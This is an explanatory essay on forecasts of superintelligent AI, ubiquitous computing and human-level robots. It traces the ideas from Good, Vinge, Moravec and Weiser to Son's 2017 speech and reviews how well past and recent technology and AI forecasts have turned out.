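# Predictions of superintelligent AI, computers in everyday objects and human-level robots: how credible they are and what they would require

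## What exactly is being predicted, and who first predicted it?

For decades, writers on the future of computing have made three predictions, often together: that machines will far exceed human thinking (superintelligence), that almost every object will contain a computer (ubiquitous computing), and that robots will match people in physical skill (human-level robots). Different people first worked out each one, between the 1960s and the early 1990s. A 2017 speech includes all three, with dates.

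Masayoshi Son, chairman and chief executive of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, gave the speech on 27 February 2017 at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, the mobile phone industry's main trade show. SoftBank had recently paid $32 billion for ARM, the British company that designs the processors in nearly all smartphones. *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM’s Internet of Things Business* (2017), a Reuters story published by Fortune, gives the main figures. Son said that ARM would deliver about a trillion chips over the next 20 years for the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning physical objects that send or receive data over a network, such as a connected heating control. He described a 30-year vision of computers with an IQ of 10,000 (the human average is 100), and he expected 10 billion smart robots by 2040.

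Total Telecom (2017) reported that Son expected a processor to have more transistors by 2018 than a human brain has neurons, a number he put at 30 billion. He expected superintelligence to follow within 30 years. It would then go "inside the moving device" (The Kurzweil Library, *Billionaire Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son plans to invest in singularity*, 2017), producing robots that fly, swim, or walk on two, four or a hundred legs. Son said this was why he was in a hurry to raise cash and invest it; he was then setting up a technology fund that could grow to $100 billion. Four months earlier, SoftBank's slides (2016) had already put AI "exceeding human capability" next to a trillion IoT devices, with the word "singularity" on the next page.

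Press accounts of the speech differ slightly. The Drum's *Softbank CEO at MWC* (2017) reports that the chip in a shoe will be smarter than its wearer in 20 years, while Futurism's *Son's Predictions* reports 30. Reuters reports that the trillion chips will be delivered over 20 years, while PYMNTS's *SoftBank CEO Believes Robots Will Outsmart, Outnumber Humans In 30 Years* reports that more than a trillion will be in use within 30. These are different claims, since many delivered chips will have been discarded by then. The Drum also reports that the 10 billion robots include smart cars, which changes what the number means.

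### The three terms

An IQ of 10,000 is hard to test for because IQ scores compare people with one another, and nobody scores anywhere near that high. Most forecasters now define their targets by the tasks an AI can do instead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

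Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, list eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. Forecasts can depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey they cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues take the later date to include economic deployment as well as capability. They report that even within one definition, changing how the question is framed can move the answer by ten to 15 years.

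Ubiquitous computing, which some writers call ambient computing, means many small networked computers built into ordinary objects and places, which people use without conscious attention. An embedded computer is a processor inside an object that serves the object's own function, like the one that controls an oven. Weiser set out the idea of ubiquitous computing in his 1991 article *The Computer for the 21st Century*, where he noted that light switches, thermostats, stereos and ovens already had computers in them. If embedded computers count, the forecast had come true before he made it. But Weiser meant connected computers so familiar that nobody notices them, and he expected these to become the main way people use computers in about 20 years.

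A human-level robot can do most physical tasks that an ordinary person can, in unprepared surroundings, at similar speed and reliability. "Unprepared" matters because factory robots have long been good at fixed tasks in fixed places. The predicted date depends on how capable the robot must be. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected person-sized robots with roughly the mental powers of a lizard by 2010, able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He expected a freely moving machine with human intellect by 2040, thirty years later.

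### Good and Vinge on superintelligence

The statistician Irving John Good was the first to set out the superintelligence forecast in full. He had sketched it a few years earlier (Good, 1962). In that sketch, people would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times more to reach that of a human baby, and spend a little more again to reach that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a better one.

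Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned the sketch into an argument. Its steps are short:

1. Suppose a machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good called this an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So the machine could design better machines than people can, and the machines it designs could do the same in turn.
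4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Forecasters now usually call the loop in step 3 recursive self-improvement. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He guessed that it would rely on vast artificial neural circuitry. The four steps don't imply a date, but Good separately judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

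Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, made the dated prediction that later writers argued over. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) quoted Good at length and predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year prediction for three decades, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, meaning a point past which existing models of human affairs stop working.

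Vinge's forecast was broader than Good's. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, an interface so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended largely on computer hardware, and he based the date mostly on hardware's steady improvement over the preceding decades. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

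### Moravec on robots

The hardware trend in Vinge's paper came from Moravec, who had been estimating since the early 1970s how much computing a human-like robot brain would need. His method, described in *Rise of the Robots*, starts from the retina because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do comparable work.

The retina's processing layer watches about a million small regions of the image and makes about ten detections of an edge or a movement in each region every second. An efficient program needs at least 100 computer instructions per detection. That gives

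1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain weighs 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much as the retina's 0.02 grams of processing tissue. Scaling up the retina's processing rate by that ratio gives 75 trillion instructions per second, which Moravec rounded to 100 trillion. A typical personal computer of 1999 fell short by a factor of at least a million, or about 20 doublings. Moravec wrote that computing power per dollar had doubled every two years before 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. At those rates, 20 doublings take 40, 30 or 20 years. He allowed "30 or 40" years, which matches the two earlier rates, although he described it as the present pace.

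The calculation concerns only the brain. Moravec thought that arms and bodies adequate for manual work already existed and that only the computing was missing, so "human-level" in his forecasts refers first to intellect. He expected physical skill to follow from it.

He had made the forecast several times before, for different machines. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, traced the changes himself:

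| When he made the estimate | Operations per second for a human-level brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme | In about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | Not restated | A supercomputer, given the effort that weapons laboratories receive | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s, for the book *Mind Children* | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
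| 1990s, for the book *Robot* | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Between the two books, the requirement rose tenfold and the price he had in mind fell tenfold. But the predicted date hardly changed, because the cost of computing had fallen faster than he had assumed.

### Weiser on computers that disappear

Mark Weiser coined the term "ubiquitous computing" in 1988 at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. His 1991 article starts from the psychological observation that people stop noticing what they have learned well; a literate person, for example, takes in a street sign without being aware of reading it. Weiser wanted people to stop noticing computers in the same way. His model was the electric motor. Around 1900, a single engine drove every machine in a factory through shafts and pulleys. By Weiser's day, the manual for a typical car listed 22 motors and 25 solenoids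 that the driver never thought about.

Weiser's group built prototypes in three sizes. Tabs were about an inch across, like active Post-it notes. One type was a badge that transmitted its wearer's location, so that doors opened for the wearer and phone calls were forwarded to them. Pads were the size of a sheet of paper. They belonged to nobody and lay around like scrap paper, and Weiser considered a pad that people had to carry from room to room a failure. Boards were the size of a blackboard. Weiser set a goal of hundreds of computers per room after counting the things with writing on them in an ordinary room. He found more than 100 at tab size, 10 or 20 at pad size, and one or two at board size.

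He described the obstacles more precisely than the other three did. He expected cheap low-power processors and displays to be ready by the end of the 1990s. Software was "more problematic", because operating systems of the time assumed that a computer's parts stay the same while it runs, and his system would have devices being added and removed all day. Wireless networks could not yet support hundreds of machines in a room. He also warned that computers in every room that sense the people near them could give a government or an employer unprecedented powers of surveillance.

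Unlike the other forecasts, Weiser's does not depend on a breakthrough in AI. He argued that a computer that merely knows which room it is in can already do a lot, and that "no revolution in artificial intelligence is needed". Two years later, Vinge combined the idea of computers in everyday objects with that of superintelligence. He wrote that if networks reached far enough into "ubiquitous embedded systems", the Singularity might look as if all our artifacts had suddenly woken. Son's prediction about a chip in a shoe fits Vinge's version.

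### Whether, when, and how widely

A prediction such as "10 billion smart robots by 2040" combines answers to three questions: whether anyone can build the technology (feasibility), when it will first work (timing), and how long it will then take to become common (diffusion).

Moravec was unusually open about what his forecast required. He assumed that the mind arises entirely from physical law and that a computer can simulate physical law. He explained that this assumption might fail if robots had enough computing power to match the whole brain but still lacked some human or animal skill. Vinge likewise acknowledged that some philosophers and physicists denied that machines could be minds. Son, at least as the press reported his speech, took feasibility for granted. He gave an IQ figure as part of a prediction about timing, and the figures of a trillion chips and 10 billion robots to describe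 how widely the technology would spread.

Even summaries of a single book often confuse when a technology will first exist with when it will be widespread. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, by 2028. Kirkus Reviews quotes the book as saying that robots with human intelligence will be "common within fifty years", or by 2038. Both forecasts are Moravec's, and they are compatible because the first dates the arrival of such machines and the second their spread. His later account of a $10,000 computer describes the price of the hardware, and that hardware might be available well before anybody knows how to program it.

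Sarma and colleagues make a similar division for AGI. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The gaps between these stages vary widely. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Software can be downloaded, but every robot and embedded chip has to be manufactured, so there is no reason to expect the technologies in all three forecasts to spread at the same rate.

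### How to read a date

Most published dates are medians. A forecaster whose median is 2047 thinks the technology is as likely as not to exist by then, and the other half of the probability covers every later year and "never". Good's "more probable than not" within the twentieth century amounts to a median no later than 2000. A date from a survey summarises many people's estimates, and individual estimates may be decades earlier or later.

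The median is one point on a probability distribution, which spreads the forecaster's belief over all the possible years. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2047, but one gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2040 and 90% by 2055, while the other gives 10% by 2028 and only 70% by 2100. The second forecaster sees a real chance of arrival within a few years, but also a 30% chance that it won't happen by 2100. Technology forecasts usually have long late tails like this, which often make the median later than the single most likely year. Vinge's "surprised if before 2005 or after 2030" is a rough distribution in words, with a range but no percentages.

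Many AI forecasts also hold only if no one slows development or if investment keeps growing, though these conditions are often unstated. Sarma and colleagues state that their analysis largely assumes the current course of investment and improvement will persist, and they list a technical plateau, tighter credit and regulation among the things that could end it. Vinge was almost certain that no one would slow development. He argued that any advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else makes the advance first. He was less sure about hardware. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, he wrote, the machines of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power, and the Singularity might never come.

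Moravec's ten-year estimate of 1974 depended on an Apollo-scale effort costing a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade it was clear to him that nobody would pay for one, so the estimate was never tested, and its failure doesn't count against his reasoning.

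## How have earlier predictions of this kind turned out?

Good's deadline, the end of the twentieth century, passed without anyone building an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge's range doesn't end until 2030. Famous cases like these prove little, because anyone can pick a success or a failure to suit an argument. A few researchers have instead graded large batches of old forecasts by a fixed rule and counted the results.

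### Old technology forecasts, graded in bulk

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 one that might still come true, a 4 one that was wrong, and a 5 one that was baffling. About 45 of the 100 met the passing standard, an average rating of 2 or better.

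About 80% of the predictions about computing and communication were judged correct. Albright attributed this to self-sustaining trends: better components allow more complex uses, and falling costs let more people experiment, whose work further improves the components.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists the best and worst items, which suggest that forecasts also did better when the technology already existed. The four best were cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and applications for lasers. Engineers already had computers, satellites and lasers in 1967, so these forecasts were mostly about wider and cheaper use. Two of the four worst were about human hibernation, which had never been done.

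Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but found evidence against this in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated as even bets "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one, or a probability of 83%. If everything on the main list was likelier than everything on the second, each of the 100 had to be above 83%. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of a general-knowledge answer are right 70 to 80% of the time.

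In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) drew on a project that checked 300 forecasts to test whether nine attributes affected accuracy. Only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect. Numerical methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, which Fye and colleagues could not explain from their data. Predicted dates were too early as often as they were too late, so readers cannot apply a standard correction to a published date.

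Muehlhauser's employer, a grantmaking organisation then called Open Philanthropy, commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if its timing was off by at most 30% of the predicted interval, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Of the forecasts checked, 152 succeeded, or 35%. The rate was similar for technology forecasts, at 37%, and for the 32 forecasts Mullins could check from Kahn and Wiener's book, of which 12 succeeded. Albright's panel had rated the same book's forecasts more favourably, using a looser rule and the full list.

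In this sample, 36% of forecasts looking more than 20 years ahead succeeded, compared with 34% of ten-year forecasts. But the permitted error grows with the interval, so a ten-year forecast may miss by three years and a 30-year forecast by nine. Forecasts that extrapolated a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for expert forecasts. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, however, so the gap may have more to do with that report than with experts.

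Some earlier forecasts were fairly accurate. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, scored forecasts that military writers made in the 1990s about 2020 and found an average accuracy of 0.76. Again, forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those about physical effects. Three separate sets of graders have now found some advantage for computing forecasts, but only Fye and colleagues also found one for robot forecasts.

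### Predictions of when AI will arrive

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. There was little agreement among the dates, and gaps of fifty years between forecasters were common.

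Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of writing. One explanation is that such a date is soon enough to make the work seem important but too late to prove the forecaster wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

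Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, rested on a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they misread one column as recording whether the forecaster was an expert. The column recorded how the forecaster had reached the date, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks each appear in both the "expert" and "non-expert" groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

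When Armstrong regrouped the data by occupation, 54% of predictions by people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The samples are small, but the difference is consistent with AI Impacts' suspicion, raised elsewhere, that optimists are more likely to enter the field and that publishers prefer early dates.

The database also held 15 predictions that had already failed, and Armstrong and Sotala thought it damning that these looked just like the rest.

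That resemblance is weak evidence, though, because only predictions for dates up to 2012 could have failed by then. A prediction for 2045 could not yet be checked, even if the reasoning behind it was bad.

### Kurzweil's own marks and other people's

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published predictions for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He later graded his own predictions for 2009, counting 102 of 108 correct by one tally and 127 of 147 by another. *Assessing Kurzweil* compares these figures with outside gradings, none of which supports an accuracy above 50%. The harshest group of graders called 30% of the predictions true and 57% false. Graders consistently found slightly more than a tenth impossible to judge.

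The list for 2019 did much worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, volunteer graders marked 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on 10%. One false prediction was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images convincing enough to make people think the caller was in the room.

Even Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too high. He expected an affordable computer in 2019 to perform 20 million billion calculations per second. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed about 11 trillion. That is about 1,800 times fewer than he predicted, although the two figures may not count exactly the same operations.

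These percentages alone don't measure skill. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the instructions to the volunteers, told them to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. Kurzweil's predictions were mostly specific and ambitious, and *Assessing Kurzweil* treats even 30% as far better than chance. He did poorly at assessing himself. A reader who trusted Kurzweil's own count would have expected most of the 2019 predictions to come true, but only about a quarter did, including the weakly true ones.

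### Brooks's dates

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, tried to make his forecasts easier to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He used three labels:

- NET ("no earlier than") means that the event will not happen before the year given.
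- BY means that it will happen by that year.
- NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050.

Brooks concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that after eight years his predictions had held up well but were a little too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought him a pessimist when he made them in 2018. By mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he had judged every prediction dated before 2030, including seven that he judged early. Nineteen remained open, five of them labelled NIML ("not in my lifetime").

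Brooks was clearly right about electric cars. He predicted that they would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, which some readers found offensively gloomy, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. He also predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks saw no way for it to grow from ten cities to 50 in 2027.

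He admits several errors. He expected frequent suborbital tourist flights by 2026, but one of the two companies stopped flying in 2024 to build new vehicles and the other paused its programme for two years to work on a Moon lander. He expected some large city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, but no city, except perhaps Singapore, has seriously considered it. He also expected governments to fund research on robots that help old people wash and get out of bed, and they largely didn't. But he failed to foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which launched 46 times in its first eight years and 582 times in its first sixteen.

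Brooks gives himself a "no and yes" on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. He correctly predicted that a new "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published its key paper. But he had no idea that it would be language models.

His score needs careful interpretation because most of his predictions are "no earlier than" (NET) predictions, which fail only if the event comes early. "Not before 2028" is equally correct whether the event comes in 2029 or 2129. A long run of successes therefore shows that he was right to doubt other people's dates, but it is much weaker evidence that he could have supplied better ones. He also scores his own predictions. Waymo's cars look driverless, but he points out that remote staff advise them and that gig workers close doors passengers leave open, and he has therefore argued that the technology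 originally promised by companies has not arrived. He waived this objection when scoring his 50-city prediction, which made the test harder for him.

### Promises that came late

Brooks made many of his predictions in response to company promises, and his predictions have been more accurate than the promises. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was the first to run a regular driverless taxi service in a major American city. It suspended operations in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and General Motors closed it in December 2024. According to Brooks, Tesla's taxis still had a human driver in mid-2026, either in the taxi or in a chase car behind it.

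He predicted that people would land on Mars, using cargo sent ahead of them, in 2032 at the earliest. That was much later than the head of SpaceX was then predicting, but he now thinks his own date was wildly optimistic. SpaceX's Starship rocket had still not reached orbit by the start of 2026.

These promises were all about machines that have to work safely among people or are expensive to build and launch. Company leaders have predicted recent AI software more accurately, though the dates they give still tend to be too early.

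### Forecasts of AI since 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest allows a more exact comparison of predictions with outcomes, because 421 people gave numerical forecasts for the end of 2025 and the outcomes are now known. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published the results.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
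| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

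The benchmark forecasts were good, though less remarkable than they look in the second column. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-Bench, and the organisers updated the survey's reference figures some weeks after it opened. A forecaster who knew about o3 had to predict a rise from 24% to 40% on FrontierMath, which is much easier than predicting a rise from 2%.

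The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which they underestimated. This was partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, as it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Even from that figure, the two- to threefold annual growth that many respondents expected would have given at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Most respondents already expected AI to advance fast, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

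*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, can be tested more strictly because it describes month by month how AI might reach superintelligence. In early 2026, its writers compared the first part of the scenario with what had happened. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. Most of the predictions without numbers were on pace, though the leading American companies were closer together than predicted.

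The 65% is an average by category, which the writers preferred because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise dominate. If each prediction counts equally, the average is 75% and the median 84%. By October 2026, Todd (2026) was citing a range of 70 to 90% in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, where the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

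Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, compared how well several groups predicted AI progress over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. When they said "six months", a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

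He includes his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person three hours, and it could do so by April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the two passed $100 billion by July.

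Todd gives two reasons for his own forecasting errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new, but the new rate continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise over time. Early on, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, so high scores may follow low ones sooner than a forecaster expects.

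Todd grades several of these forecasts before their deadlines, which makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A forecast that was too slow is proved wrong as soon as AI passes the predicted level, while one that was too fast stays open until the deadline. An October tally of forecasts for December will therefore tend to show a larger share of underestimates than the final tally. For example, Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies, which he thinks may prove too high, was still open when he wrote. Early grading can't explain the mathematics results, which are too far ahead of the forecasts.

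The annual State of AI Report (2026) shows that results differ when forecasts go beyond benchmarks and revenue. Since 2018 each edition has made about ten predictions for the following year, which the next edition grades. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were right (48%), 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Giving half credit for the partly right ones raises the score to 57%. In the editions up to 2024, predictions about what AI companies would do scored 75%, research 63%, hardware 44%, and investment and geopolitics 38% each. Most misses were errors of timing. For example, the 2018 edition predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. The next edition graded this a miss, but it had happened by 2022.

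Their worst recent prediction was that investment in humanoid robots would fade because nobody had found a product that customers wanted. Investors kept funding the robots.

### Why track records mislead

Vague wording is the most basic problem in judging old forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 prediction that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a machine that does well only on IQ tests, so the verdict depends on how strict the grader is. Few old forecasts state how confident the forecaster was, which also makes accuracy hard to judge, because being right half the time is excellent for someone who claimed 50% confidence and terrible for someone who claimed 95%.

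Scores also depend on which predictions get graded. Mullins could check only 57% of the usable forecasts, and vaguer ones may be harder to check. A forecaster who compiles a personal list afterwards has even more freedom to choose which predictions to include. Scores depend on difficulty too. The State of AI Report deliberately predicts unlikely events, so its 48% could reflect more skill than a higher score on safe predictions. To judge that skill, a researcher would need to know how a simple rule or an ordinary member of the public would have done on the same questions. Muehlhauser found that such comparisons were rarely possible, and he was not convinced by the random-guess comparisons in the studies by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins.

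Forecasters often have little reason to be accurate. Muehlhauser noted that the people who made or funded even the most prominent long-range studies he had seen did not later check the forecasts. Some forecasters also have a reason to predict early dates. Son made his predictions while raising money for a fund, and a company that promises driverless cars next year is also recruiting staff and investors. Such forecasts can still have value. Todd's comparison suggests that AI company leaders knew something about their own products that outsiders didn't.

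The gap between first arrival and common use also makes predictions harder to grade. Mullins says that a prediction of flying cars had come true by 2010, because somebody had developed one, but a prediction that they would be commonplace had not. Brooks says that 2036 is the earliest any American with enough money will be able to buy a flying car.

Brooks argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the world economy move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming one speed for all. Recent AI fits this pattern. Although Todd underestimated the models, he correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by 2026. By the end of 2025, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks, more than the 4% that most forecasters had predicted but still a small share.

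### From benchmark scores to a first-ever event

The AI Digest survey can help test whether forecasters who predicted benchmark scores well in 2025 deserve more trust about superintelligence. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted the scores about equally well, and the second group's small advantage was not statistically significant.

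Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why that matters:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if AI arrives early ÷ probability of the evidence if AI arrives late).

If both groups thought the actual scores were about equally likely, the fraction is close to 1 and the scores hardly change the odds of an early versus a late arrival. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect a late arrival if they think benchmarks leave out much of what matters. Epoch AI names this as a central difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that the most advanced AI is still decades away. RE-Bench illustrates the concern on Erdil's side, since its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once.

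The scores are also weaker evidence than five independent tests would be. A model that does well on one of the five benchmarks tends to do well on the others, so together they are closer to one or two tests, and they all covered a single year.

Predicting when something will first happen requires knowing how fast a trend is moving and how far it has to go. Benchmarks provide good evidence about the speed but little evidence about the distance, because nobody knows which score, if any, corresponds to superintelligence. The trend ran faster than Moravec had assumed, but he also raised his estimate of the distance, so his predicted date hardly changed between his two books.

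Armstrong and Sotala describe a similar division between "grind" and "insight". Grind is known work that needs more effort and money, so people can estimate how long it will take. An insight is an idea that nobody has had yet, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a famous problem. Forecasting AI from computing trends works only if the forecaster can show that grind is enough, and many of the predictions in their database didn't show this.

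The best evidence since then that this caution can go too far comes from mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of those problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated the solution, which could take years, but by October AI had solved hundreds of lesser open problems. Todd had given this kind of breakthrough a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and its ability to make new discoveries.

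So the rise in FrontierMath scores did foreshadow something that had never happened before, and the forecasters who dismissed it were wrong. Forecasters who predicted a late date for superintelligence because of slow progress in mathematics should now move it earlier. Those who based a late date on slow progress in physical work, or in research where nobody can quickly check an answer, have much less reason to change it. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a proof is right or wrong and a computer can often check it.

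## How do forecasters put a date on superintelligence?

Few forecasters date superintelligence directly. Most predict when an earlier milestone will arrive, such as AGI or AI that can take over AI research, and some then estimate how much longer superintelligence will take after that. They reach their dates by surveying experts, pooling estimates on a forecasting platform, extending a trend in test results, or modelling how AI research produces better AI.

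### Surveys of experts

AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents get a list of years and give, for each year, the probability that machines will outperform humans at every task by then. Others get a list of probabilities and name a year for each. AI Impacts then fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

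The median forecasts in the 2023 survey were 2047 for this question and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues point out that the medians a year earlier were 2060 and 2164. The 48-year shift in the labour forecast in about twelve months suggests that many respondents had no firm view to begin with. The effects of wording suggest the same, since a person with a settled view would give matching answers whichever list they received.

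Relying on surveys means assuming that people who build AI have also thought hard about when it will reach a given level. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which sets out a rival method, concludes that most of them haven't, and that experts are nowhere near a consensus. The 2023 answers also predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which sped up progress on many tests from late 2024.

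The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the second problem by repeatedly questioning a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. It counts AI as AGI only if it does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported a median forecast of an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

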